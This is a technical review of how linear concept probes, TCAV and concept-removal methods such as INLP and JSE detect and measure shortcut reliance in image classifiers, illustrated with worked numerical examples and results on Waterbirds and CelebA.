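*Probing the Probes* also proposes three measures that test for the problem more directly. One of them, *hard accuracy*, is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that don't contain the concept. A "horse" probe that responds to pasture should do much worse on these images.

The *segmentation score* shows where in the image a linear probe's evidence comes from. The probe's score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each position in the layer's grid (the researchers divide the constant b equally among the positions). The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.

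*Augmentation robustness* measures how much a change that preserves the concept, such as flipping the image or removing its colour, moves the representation along the probe's direction:

R = 1 − average of |w · Δz| / ‖Δz‖,

where w has length 1 and Δz is the change in the representation. A score of 1 means that the change is always perpendicular to the probe's direction.

These are the first two measures for some of the probes. A *segmentation probe* learns to predict which grid positions the object covers. "Shared weights" means the probe uses the same weight for a unit at every position.

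| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Classifier, shared weights | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, shared weights | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

The fall from 83% to 55% is the paper's strongest evidence that ordinary probes depend on the surroundings. Images that the researchers generated to activate the probes are further evidence, since they contained roads for "car" and grass for "horse". For "building", the probe often responded to an upper corner of the image, possibly as a sign of sky.

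Hard accuracy may overstate the problem, though. Some objects cover only about 1% of the image, and a small cut-out on an unrelated scene could confuse a probe that does respond to the object. Even the best probe reached only 61%, which suggests that the altered images are difficult in themselves. The segmentation probe lost only 4 percentage points, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with.

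The other two measures also need baselines. If an object covers 16% of an image, a probe with even contributions across the image would have a segmentation score of 0.16. On the robustness measure, a random direction in a 10,000-dimensional space would score about 0.99, because it is nearly perpendicular to any particular change. The classifier's score of 0.94 for background changes is below this baseline, so it isn't reassuring.

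### Classifier weights or a difference between means?

*Probing the Probes* found the lowest hard accuracy for mean differences, yet other researchers recommend them as the more accurate way to estimate a direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the term Pattern-CAV for a direction that describes how the representation changes with the concept label t:

h = covariance(z, t) / variance(t).

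For a concept that is either present or absent, this direction points along the difference between the two means. Adding noise that has mean zero and is independent of the label doesn't change the expected covariance, so the direction stays the same.

The same noise can tilt a classifier's weights away from the concept's direction, as in the earlier example with units c + n and n. Pahde and colleagues prove that classifier training favors such tilted directions whenever the noise is correlated across units, unless the noise lies exactly along the concept's direction or perpendicular to it.

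Rescaling a unit can also move a classifier's direction away from the concept's effect. Suppose switching a concept on changes two units by (1, 1), and a classifier has weights (1, 1). If the first unit's values become ten times larger, the effect becomes (10, 1), but an unpenalised logistic classifier can make exactly the same predictions with weights (0.1, 1). The cosine between the effect and the weights then falls from 1 to about 0.2, while the mean difference still follows the effect exactly.

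To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed to know the correct direction, so they planted concepts in images and recorded how the representation changed between versions of each image with and without the concept. The concepts were a timestamp on skin-lesion photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets, mean differences were closer to the true change than classifier weights were. The classifiers, however, were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

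The better direction, the mean difference, also helped remove a shortcut. The researchers added the timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images, and VGG16 learned to rely on it. When every test image had a timestamp, accuracy was 28%. Retraining the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the estimated direction raised accuracy to at most 37% with classifier directions and to 69% with the mean difference. The advantage was much smaller in some other networks, and accuracy barely differed between methods when the shortcut was naturally occurring band-aids.

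Mean differences did well here under favourable conditions. Pahde and colleagues had planted the artifacts, so little else varied systematically with them, and the birds' other parts were random. Their proof assumes that everything except the concept is independent of its label. A correlated concept breaks that assumption and adds the term ρv to the mean difference. More images don't remove this term, but only make the estimate of u + ρv more precise.

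A classifier can do better in this situation because it can learn from the exceptions. Take perpendicular u and v of length 1 again, with noise of variance σ² in every direction. With enough images, a classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to

(1 − ρ² + σ²)·u + ρσ²·v.

Without noise, the second term vanishes, because images in which a and b disagree show that b adds nothing. With ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the weight along v is 59% of the weight along u. As the noise grows, the ratio approaches 80%, the same as for the mean difference. When the layer encodes a only faintly, b provides extra evidence about it, and a classifier trained to predict a has good reason to use it. (There is also a theorem that maximum-margin probes can use a correlated feature even when the concept alone would separate the examples perfectly.)

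| Problem in the probe set | Mean difference | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to the concept | Averages out with enough images | Turn to cancel the noise if it is correlated across units |
| One unit has a much larger scale | Follows the concept's effect | Can turn the opposite way |
| Another concept correlated with this one | Always includes it, in proportion to ρ | Include it mainly if the concept's own signal is noisy or exceptions are few |

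*Probing the Probes* fits the last row. Its classifiers became more accurate with more images, while its mean differences did well with few images but didn't improve with more. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the hundredth hardly changes the average. A classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that one image, but with only 100 images and thousands of units, it can also do this by using an accidental feature of the photograph.

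Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for deciding whether an image contains a concept, and mean differences for estimating the concept's effect on the representation. This advice is reasonable if researchers first account for correlated concepts, which neither method does by itself.

### Taking the probe examples from one class

A shortcut concept correlates most obviously with the class label, and a researcher who uses the network's training images as the probe set brings that correlation into the probe.

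In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 images with water backgrounds show waterbirds (85%), compared with 56 of the 3,554 images with land backgrounds (2%). The difference between the mean representations of these two groups therefore contains the change from land to water, plus about 84% of the change from landbird to waterbird. A researcher who removed this "background" direction from the network would also remove much of the information about bird type.

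Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, avoid this problem by taking all the probe images from one class. For Waterbirds, that could mean comparing the 184 landbirds on water with the 3,498 landbirds on land. Bird type is the same in both groups, so its contribution cancels. They apply this rule to both classifiers and mean differences, because the confounding label would otherwise correlate with the features that define the class.

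The rule works only if both groups are otherwise representative of their class. This is plausible in Waterbirds because the researchers chose the backgrounds. But in CelebA, a direction for sex fitted only on blond people would still reflect makeup, hair length and clothing.

A direction fitted on one class also may not apply to another. The unit described earlier responded to the background only for waterbirds, so a probe fitted only on landbirds would find no effect in it. Fitting a direction for each class and comparing them would reveal the difference, but the waterbird direction would depend on only 56 images with land backgrounds.

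When the correlation is perfect, as with the patches on benign lesions, the method requires edited images. Making enough of them is easier for a probe than for training, because a few hundred may be enough for a probe.

### Backgrounds and other datasets

For most concepts, the correlated property is less clear than a class label. Photographs of horses contain grass, fences and sky, and nobody balances a dataset for all of them. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such surroundings affect linear detectors that mark which parts of an image belong to a concept. The tests covered 20 concepts from one dataset and 50 from another, in seven networks.

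Researchers cut out objects and pasted them onto ten kinds of background. They scored each detector by dividing the overlap between the area it marked and the object's true outline by the combined area of the two. They then compared the score on each kind of background with the average score on random backgrounds. For boats, one type of detector scored 14% higher on water and 11% lower on roads, which suggests that it used water as evidence of a boat.

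Schwalbe and colleagues highlight wild animals on roads, because missing one could be dangerous for a self-driving car, but the differences they measured for animals are mostly small. With the same type of detector, the score on roads was 0.9% lower for red foxes, 2.2% lower for elephants, and slightly higher for wild boars. The largest drops were in engine rooms, where scores fell for nearly every concept. This seems to reflect the difficulty of a cluttered scene more than a learned association. Potted plants scored 17% lower in gardens, perhaps because the detector also marked background plants, which would count as errors.

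These effects are much milder than the fall in hard accuracy in *Probing the Probes*. One likely reason is that Schwalbe and colleagues' detectors label each position separately. In training, the grass around a horse is labelled "not horse", so a detector that responds to grass makes mistakes on every image. A probe that only has to predict whether an image contains a horse gets no such correction.

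Refitting the detector helps locate the source of the bias. Schwalbe and colleagues fitted new detectors on objects with random backgrounds while leaving the networks unchanged. The new detectors did better on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs, so part of the bias had come from the probe set. One random background per object was enough for this improvement. The researchers suggest that any drop in performance that remains after refitting may come from the network itself, but it could also occur because a background is hard to separate from the object or because the pasted image looks unnatural.

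#### One network, two probe sets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues took their probe images from two existing datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, instead of altering the backgrounds. They used both datasets to study the same ResNet-18, which was trained to recognise scenes. They chose 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data and fitted a separate direction for each concept in each dataset.

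The probes had a mean AUROC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Moving the network's representations along one "rock" direction would therefore hardly move them along the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets cause this. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and the scenes around them probably differ too. If dogs tend to appear with sofas in one dataset and with grass in the other, the mean differences would be roughly u + ρ₁·sofa and u + ρ₂·grass, which share only the dog component, u.

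The two directions could also differ for reasons other than correlated concepts. ADE20k has only about 100 images with dogs, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even two estimates from the same dataset will differ by chance. The direction of a classifier's weights also depends on the noise in the data, which may differ between datasets. Two comparisons would help separate these causes. Fitting probes on two halves of ADE20k would show how much similarity to expect from sampling alone, and testing each probe on the other dataset would show whether the two directions still detect the same concept.

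The choice of dataset also affected methods that don't fit directions. For 60 of the 123 units the researchers examined, the best-matching concept was very different with ADE20k than with Pascal. One unit best matched "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set with a similar distribution to the network's training data. This avoids the problem with the robots' unfamiliar feet. But if the training data contain a concept bias, a probe set that matches them will contain it too. The probe images should therefore look like the training images without having the same correlations. For Waterbirds, the probe set should use the same birds and the same kinds of scenery, but show each type of bird equally often on land and water.

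### Forcing the directions apart

When balanced images are not available, researchers can also correct the directions afterwards. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* on CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in CelebA because both are more common in pictures of men, and their estimated directions are similar.

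The researchers start from mean differences and adjust all the directions together to minimise

fitting error + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each row of C is one concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term is therefore the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts' directions, and α sets how strongly the method pushes those directions towards right angles.

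In VGG16 and ResNet-18, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, while the average AUROC fell only slightly. With random starting directions and moderate values of α, AUROC was a little higher than without the penalty. Very large values of α made the directions perpendicular but largely useless for detecting their concepts. The effect also varied by concept. Detection improved for "pale skin" but got worse for "young".

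The benefit of correcting a direction is clearest when the direction is used to change a representation. Erogullari and colleagues moved the representations in an image-generating network along the direction for "necktie". The original direction also added a moustache or eyeglasses to some faces, while the corrected one added a necktie with less effect on the rest of the picture. The evidence is a few example pictures, so it doesn't show how often the correction works.

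They also added a timestamp to 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. VGG16 learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Removing the original timestamp direction from its representations slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but substantially reduced it on clean ones. Removing the corrected direction gave good accuracy on both.

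The formula for the mean difference suggests why the first attempt did so much damage. Timestamps were 80 times as common on blond faces as on others, so the timestamp direction must also have contained much of the direction for blond hair, the core feature. Taking the probe images from one class would have addressed that part of the problem too.

In the two-concept example, with ρ = 0.8 and no noise, the estimate for b points along 0.8u + v. Removing that direction from z leaves a single number, about 0.78a − 0.62b. The removal weakens a, and b still affects the representation, with the opposite sign. Removing v instead would have eliminated b and left a intact.

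#### What right angles assume

Forcing concept directions to be orthogonal recovers the correct ones only if they are already perpendicular, and for some concepts they probably aren't. A network may encode beards and moustaches partly through the same facial-hair features, in which case the correct directions would overlap. Similarly, the correct directions for two colours can have a negative cosine because the colours exclude each other.

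Even when the true directions are perpendicular, making the estimates perpendicular may not recover them, because many other pairs are perpendicular too. In the example with ρ = 0.8 and equally long vectors, rotating both estimates apart by the same angle until they are perpendicular happens to give exactly u and v. If the network instead encodes b three times as strongly as a, the estimate for a starts 67° from its correct direction and the estimate for b starts 15° from its own. The same kind of equal rotation then leaves both 26° off, which improves the direction for a but worsens the one for b. Erogullari and colleagues' method balances the rotation against the fitting error, so it won't follow this example exactly, but it has no information about which estimate was further off.

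The researchers state that the method also assumes far more dimensions than concepts. Large layers easily meet this assumption, but perpendicularity is a weak constraint in them because, as *Probing the Probes* points out, most directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Although a high cosine similarity between the directions for unrelated concepts is a warning sign, a low one doesn't show that either direction is correct.

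Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC, which they describe as a proxy, to check that the directions still represent their concepts. This proxy is unreliable when the evaluation images contain the same correlations as the probe set, because a "necktie" direction that responds to beards can then score well. The same problem affects audits of whole networks. Pahde and colleagues use a more direct check, comparing each direction with the change between two versions of an image that differ only in the concept. This is possible with the computer-generated birds because a program can replace a beak without changing the tail. For neckties in photographs, someone would have to add or remove the necktie without changing anything else about the person.

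## If a concept can be decoded, does the network use it?

A direction that captures a concept perfectly shows only that the network's representation contains the information. In the earlier example of a readout with weights (1, 0), a probe decodes the background without error, but the background has no effect on the answer. Trained networks also encode information they don't use, so testing whether a network uses a concept requires some form of intervention.

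### Properties that cannot help with the task

A clear demonstration comes from language rather than images. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to separate the three classes. They then froze the networks and fitted probes with one hidden layer to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained on an equally large random sample, in which tense varied. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

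These are the probe accuracies for one of the four types of network. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from pretraining. The networks started with word vectors already trained on large amounts of text, and those vectors reflect tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell to between 60% and 64%. That was still above chance, and accuracy was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

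Training only on past-tense sentences, though, gives a network no reason to use tense but also no reason to ignore it, so its answers might change on a present-tense sentence. A second experiment partly addresses this problem by varying an irrelevant property throughout training. The inputs were two strings of the letters a and b, and the first string implied the second if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, which had nothing to do with the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance. They did worse on networks with fewer units, although those networks did the task about as well, so a large network may simply have room for information it doesn't need.

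The percentages apply only to these text networks, but the reasoning carries over to images. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar result with colours and shapes, where features that a task didn't need became less decodable but stayed above chance. ImageNet pretraining has the same role as the word vectors, and it made the Waterbirds background decodable before anyone had trained the network on Waterbirds. Researchers could easily adapt the control by pasting every bird onto land, training a network on those images, and probing it for water backgrounds. If that probe does as well as one fitted to a network trained on the biased images, the second probe's accuracy is no evidence that its network uses the background as a shortcut.

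Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This is most convincing in the last layer. A linear probe with enough data will normally detect any difference between the average representations of images with and without the concept. If there is no difference, a linear readout gives both groups the same average logits. The argument is weaker in earlier layers because the rest of the network can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't.

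### The same shortcut concept in two networks

*Representation Is Not Reliance* makes a similar comparison with images. The researchers automatically searched for concepts in a network trained on biased images and picked candidate shortcuts, each defined by a set of example image patches. They then looked for the same concepts in a network trained without the bias.

According to the abstract, the concepts were still separable and spatially coherent in the second network. They predicted the label when the test images had the bias but not when the bias was gone. They became predictive again in the second network once the researchers restored the biased distribution.

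We should expect that last result from any network that encodes the concept. A score for "water background" predicts the bird type in the Waterbirds training images but not in the balanced test images, whether or not the network uses the background to classify the bird. How well a concept predicts the label therefore depends on the audit set as much as on the network.

The researchers could trace the concepts through most layers, and the concepts weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools information across the image. The evidence for reliance comes from a separate step, in which they weakened the image regions that carried the shortcut and found that the network's reliance changed. The abstract supports the distinction between encoding and reliance, but it gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the two usually differ.

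### Changing the concept in the image

The most direct test of whether a network uses a concept is to edit the image. If the edit changes only the concept and the output changes, the network relies on the concept for that image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used manipulated backgrounds in this way and found that reliance on a cue depends on its availability as well as its predictivity, even in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

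A null result needs more care. The predicted label may stay the same while the logits move a long way, so it is better to measure the logits. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use

Δ = (logit for the predicted class) − (logit for the same class without the cue).

An average of Δ over many images can also hide effects of opposite sign, and removing one cue may have no effect while another remains. UrbanCars, one of Wang and Lu's datasets, has two planted shortcuts, the background and a second object in the scene. If the two cues were equally strong and a network's evidence for a class were the larger of them, removing either one would change nothing, but removing both would. An audit that varies several concepts together can detect this.

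Editing the representation instead of the image adds another way to get a false null. Wang and Lu run the network on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. At a chosen layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the second run, then let the first run continue. They measure the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

W = (original logit − logit after the replacement) / Δ.

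For example, suppose the logit is 5 with the cue and 2 without it, so Δ = 3. If a replacement in an early layer lowers the logit to 2.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 4.7, W is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

Wang and Lu report this kind of decline in real networks. The cue's traces first spread beyond its original location, and in later layers, replacing the activations at that location no longer undoes the cue's effect. They include only images in which removing the cue lowers the logit by at least a set amount, so they know the network relies on it. A value of W near zero in a late layer therefore means that the information has moved. Someone who tried only the late-layer replacement would wrongly conclude that the cue didn't matter.

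### Sensitivity along a concept direction

When researchers can't edit the images, they often use a concept direction v instead. TCAV, the 2018 test that gave contradictory scores in different layers, reports the share of a class's images for which the class's logit h has a positive slope along v, ∇h(z) · v > 0, where z is the layer's activation. Even a score reliably above the random level doesn't show that a step along v corresponds to a change in the named concept, or that the effect on the logit is large.

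The score ignores the size of the slope, which is easiest to see in the last layer. There h(z) = w · z plus a constant, so the slope is w · v for every image, and the score can only be 0% or 100%. Concepts with readout weights of 0.8 and 0.001 both score 100%. If the sign stays the same each time the researchers refit the direction, both results will look significant.

A misestimated direction can produce a perfect score for a concept that the network ignores. When concepts a and b have a correlation of ρ in the probe set, the difference between means for a points along u + ρv, where u and v are the true directions at right angles. Take a readout that uses only b, with weights v. The slope along the estimated direction for a is then

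v · (u + ρv) = ρ,

which is positive for every image. A correlation of 0.2, or 60% agreement, is enough for a TCAV score of 100% if the estimate is precise.

Null results are ambiguous too. A score of 50% can mean that the concept has no systematic effect, or that it raises the logit for half of the images and lowers it for the rest. A slope of zero counts as negative, so a concept can score 0% even if the network relies on it, as with the earlier unit that responded only to a complete change of background.

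Another check is to retrain the network. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* applied TCAV to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It concludes that an explanation may be statistically significant and robust to confounding factors yet still change when the network is retrained from a different random seed. The individual scores could still be right, because when two concepts predict the label equally well, different runs can rely on different ones, and TCAV should then give different scores. But the instability means that one network's score can't be treated as a fact about the dataset or the architecture.

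Planted shortcuts can be used to calibrate such methods. *Hide and Seek* (2026) presents a method that attributes a classifier's output to concepts, and tests it on classifiers trained with a shortcut in 0% to 100% of cases, in steps of 10%. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the attributions to the real concepts fell. Their size correlated with the gap in accuracy that the shortcut caused, at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. This is encouraging, but each correlation is based on 11 points, and any two quantities that change steadily with the strength of the shortcut will correlate strongly.

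### Shifting the representation

TCAV considers an infinitely small step. Researchers can also take a large one, by adding a multiple of the concept direction to the representation and running the rest of the network:

z′ = z ± α · v.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* combines this with probing. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, on photographs of western lowland gorillas. The training objective pulled representations of the same gorilla together and pushed those of different gorillas apart. The objective did not include sex or age, but linear probes could decode both in gorillas that neither the network nor the probes had trained on. The best AUROC was 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age.

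Further training had not created this information, since probes for sex did about as well on the original DINOv3. The two networks' directions for sex had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.25 in the last. Training had therefore mainly changed how the later layers encoded sex, which probe accuracy alone would not have shown.

To test reliance, the researchers pushed each photograph's representation towards the opposite sex and checked which gorillas' photographs were then nearest to it. They left out photographs of the same individual, took the five nearest remaining photographs, and recorded the most common identity among them. With α = 16, the match switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex in 24% of cases. Pushes of the same length in random directions did this in under 4% of cases.

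Large steps can damage a representation so badly that the network could give any answer. The researchers measured the distance from each unaltered representation to its nearest neighbour, and took the 99th percentile of those distances as the limit of the normal range. At α = 16, fewer than 1% of the shifted representations fell outside that range. With much larger steps nearly all of them did, so the bigger effects at those steps are weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

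The result shows that the later layers respond to this direction, but I am less confident that they respond to sex itself. Silverbacks (mature males) and adult females were at opposite ends of the direction, with blackbacks (younger males) in between, so the direction may partly represent size or silver hair. In photographs of females nursing an infant, the evidence for "female" often came partly from the infant. A random direction is also a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the network uses. Shifting along the direction for another decodable property, such as pose, would be a stronger control.

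The polar bear data in the same study show how such correlated features can arise. Two of the zoos had only female bears, so the enclosure helps to predict sex. When the researchers held out a whole zoo, the probe's AUROC was 1.0, but the test included only two bears.

Age is the better example of why a network may use a concept even when changing it in the representation has little effect. Age was about as decodable as sex, but steps along its direction had a substantial effect only once many representations had left the normal range. Gorillas with the same age label formed tighter clusters, and the researchers found that pushing a representation out of its cluster often made it collapse. Age could therefore strongly affect which images the network represents as similar and still be hard to change in this way.

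A null result can also have more ordinary causes. The step may be too small, the network may use another copy of the concept, or the direction may be wrong, as in the earlier example with units c + n and n.

### Erasing the concept

The opposite approach is to remove the concept and see whether the network gets worse at its task. *Amnesic probing* does this with iterative null-space projection (INLP). A researcher fits a linear probe for the concept, scales its weights w to length 1, and removes that direction from every representation:

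z′ = z − (w · z)w.

The researcher then fits a new probe to what is left of the representation, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe can decode the concept. In amnesic probing, if task accuracy falls, the researcher concludes that the network was using the concept.

Ravichander and colleagues accept only half of this reasoning. If accuracy holds up after the concept is removed, they conclude that the network didn't need it for the task, but they don't think a fall in accuracy shows that the concept was important. Even the first conclusion depends on complete removal and on the choice of audit images. On images with the training bias, a network that uses both the bird and the background may do nearly as well using the bird alone. On images where the bird and background are mismatched, removing the background shortcut should raise accuracy.

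#### Why removal can damage the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain why a fall in accuracy is such poor evidence. They consider the best case for a probe, a representation in which one set of units encodes only the concept, another encodes only the task, and the concept units perfectly separate images with the concept from images without it. The probe cannot gain accuracy by using the task units.

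A maximum-margin probe can use the task's units even when the concept's units are enough to decode the concept. Suppose a probe uses only the concept's units. If the task's units also separate the examples closest to its boundary by concept, giving the task's units some weight moves the boundary further from those examples. Kumar and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin probe always gives the task's units some weight in this case. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

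A small example shows how much harm this can do. One unit encodes the bird and another the background, and the bird matches the background in 90% of the images. None of the few mismatched images happens to lie close to the boundary between water and land.

| Image | Share | Bird and background units | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
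| Landbird on land | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Landbird on water | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A background probe with weights (0, 1) makes no mistakes and has a margin of 1. A probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) also makes no mistakes, but its margin is 1.41, the largest possible. Maximizing the margin therefore produces a background probe that weights the bird as heavily as the background.

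Suppose a bird classifier uses only the first unit, has never relied on the background, and starts with 100% accuracy. After the removal, it has no information for classifying the matched images and performs at chance on them, so its accuracy falls to 10% + 90%/2 = 55%. Amnesic probing would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the classifier had been using the background.

The removal also mixes the two concepts. The first unit now contains (bird − background)/2, so a classifier that ignored the background before is sensitive to it afterwards. Another round of removal doesn't repair this, because the remaining points lie on a single line and removing that line leaves nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first step damages the task's features in a way that later steps can't undo, and that enough steps can destroy the whole representation.

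Their experiments use text and do not rely on the simplifying assumptions of the proofs. They trained classifiers on examples in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers should not use it. They then applied INLP using data in which the concept and the label were correlated to different degrees. In one task, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the two were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. In two tasks with Twitter posts, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, final accuracy was below 60%.

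As with the past-tense sentences, a concept that never varied in training may still have an effect. The synthetic task is therefore the most convincing, because the researchers could change the concept, sentence length, and measure the effect directly. All the classifiers ended up guessing in that task too, and stopping early didn't solve the problem. At 80% agreement, when accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before the removal, so the procedure had created some of the reliance it was supposed to detect.

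Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe for the concept fails. It left the networks' reliance on the concept largely unchanged in both Twitter tasks, partly because the probe's accuracy is a poor target. On the Waterbirds training images, for example, a background probe can score 95% by detecting the bird alone. A probe that succeeds after removal may therefore be detecting a correlated feature instead of the concept, and a drop in accuracy to the level of the correlation doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

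#### Estimating the concept and the task together

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) offer a partial remedy in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, which came before their work on whitening. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) fits a background direction and a bird direction at the same time, keeping the two perpendicular, and repeats this to build a set of directions for each. A direction counts as background only if it predicts the background better than guessing *and* better than it predicts the bird. The second condition is new and is meant to stop the method from removing information about the bird by mistake.

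JSE assumes that both concepts lie along linear directions and that the two sets of directions are perpendicular. The test used a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with 90% agreement. After each kind of removal, a new linear classifier for the type of bird was fitted and tested on balanced images. The middle columns each give two figures, one for each type of bird.

| Removal method | Matched images | Mismatched images | Worst cell |
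|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

(The last column averages the worst cell of each of five runs, so it can be lower than any of the other figures in its row.)

After INLP or LEACE, the classifier did worst on the combinations that were most common in training. If it had ignored the background, it would have done equally well on matched and mismatched images, so this result suggests that the background now counted in the opposite direction, as in the two-concept example in the previous section. With JSE, the classifier did about equally well in all four cells.

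On CelebA, again at 90% agreement, JSE raised accuracy in the worst cell from 55.3% to 74.4%, compared with 59.6% for LEACE. On a text task, LEACE did better, with 67.6% to JSE's 63.4%. The researchers suspect that the two concepts overlap in that network's representations, which would violate the assumption that their directions are perpendicular. When they set the true directions at 75° to each other in simulated data, JSE removed a little of the task information and left a little of the concept, but still did better than the alternatives.

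These experiments fit a new classifier after the removal, so they show which information survives rather than what the original readout used. A further test with text comes closer to measuring reliance. The researchers trained a classifier only on sentences that didn't end in "!!", then removed the "!!" concept with each method. A sound method should not change this classifier's accuracy, and only JSE left it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues recommend this check for any removal method, and it would be sensible to run it before interpreting a fall in accuracy as evidence of reliance.

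JSE also needs exceptions to the correlation. If the background matches the bird in every image, the two labels are identical, and no direction can predict one better than the other. A small dataset with a strong correlation has too few exceptions to estimate the directions precisely. Researchers can easily add exceptions to Waterbirds by pasting more birds onto the wrong background, but anyone who can do that can also change an image's background and see directly whether the network's output changes.

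## How well can an audit tell a learned shortcut from a mere correlation?

An auditor who cannot edit images has to work with whatever correlations the audit set contains. Suppose a hospital checks a skin-cancer classifier on its own photographs, and most of the melanomas appear next to a ruler. A probe for rulers can then succeed by detecting melanoma, even if the network ignores rulers. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring all concepts together instead of one at a time, so that a concept is not credited with variance that a stronger one already explains.

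### Dividing up a layer's variance

ICON (short for "independent canonical concepts") needs a layer's representations of the audit images, labels for each concept, and the outcome, which is the class label or whatever else the network predicts. The method rescales every unit and every label to mean 0 and variance 1, then works in four steps:

1. Find a weighted sum of the units and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as much as possible. This is partial least squares. If H contains the units and C the labels, including the outcome, it chooses weights u and v of length 1 to maximise the covariance of Hu and Cv.
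2. Subtract what these sums account for from H and C, and repeat on the remainder. Each new component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Stop when another would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between units and labels.
3. For each component Hu, rank the labels by their squared weights in v and use them to predict the component, adding one label at a time. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the labels before it left unexplained. This is a sequential sum of squares.
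4. Convert the credits into shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over the components. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

For example, suppose one unit tracks the background exactly, and the background matches the bird type in 95% of the audit images, a correlation of 0.9. By itself, bird type explains 0.9² = 81% of the unit's variance. In ICON, the background comes first and explains 100%, which leaves no variance for bird type to explain.

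When two labels are correlated, the data cannot show which one the shared variance belongs to, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. They chose to assign all of it to the stronger label to keep false positives low.

### Simulated images

To compare ICON's output with the correct answer, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a program that draws simple synthetic brain images. They defined 100 concepts, only 15 of which affect the images. Sixty of the others correlate with one of those 15, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They trained 90 networks to predict a yes/no outcome, then gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

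The correct importance of a concept is the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept would cause. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the correct and estimated shares, after rescaling each set to add up to 1. An error of 0.34 means that 34% of the importance is assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON's error | Best alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
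| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

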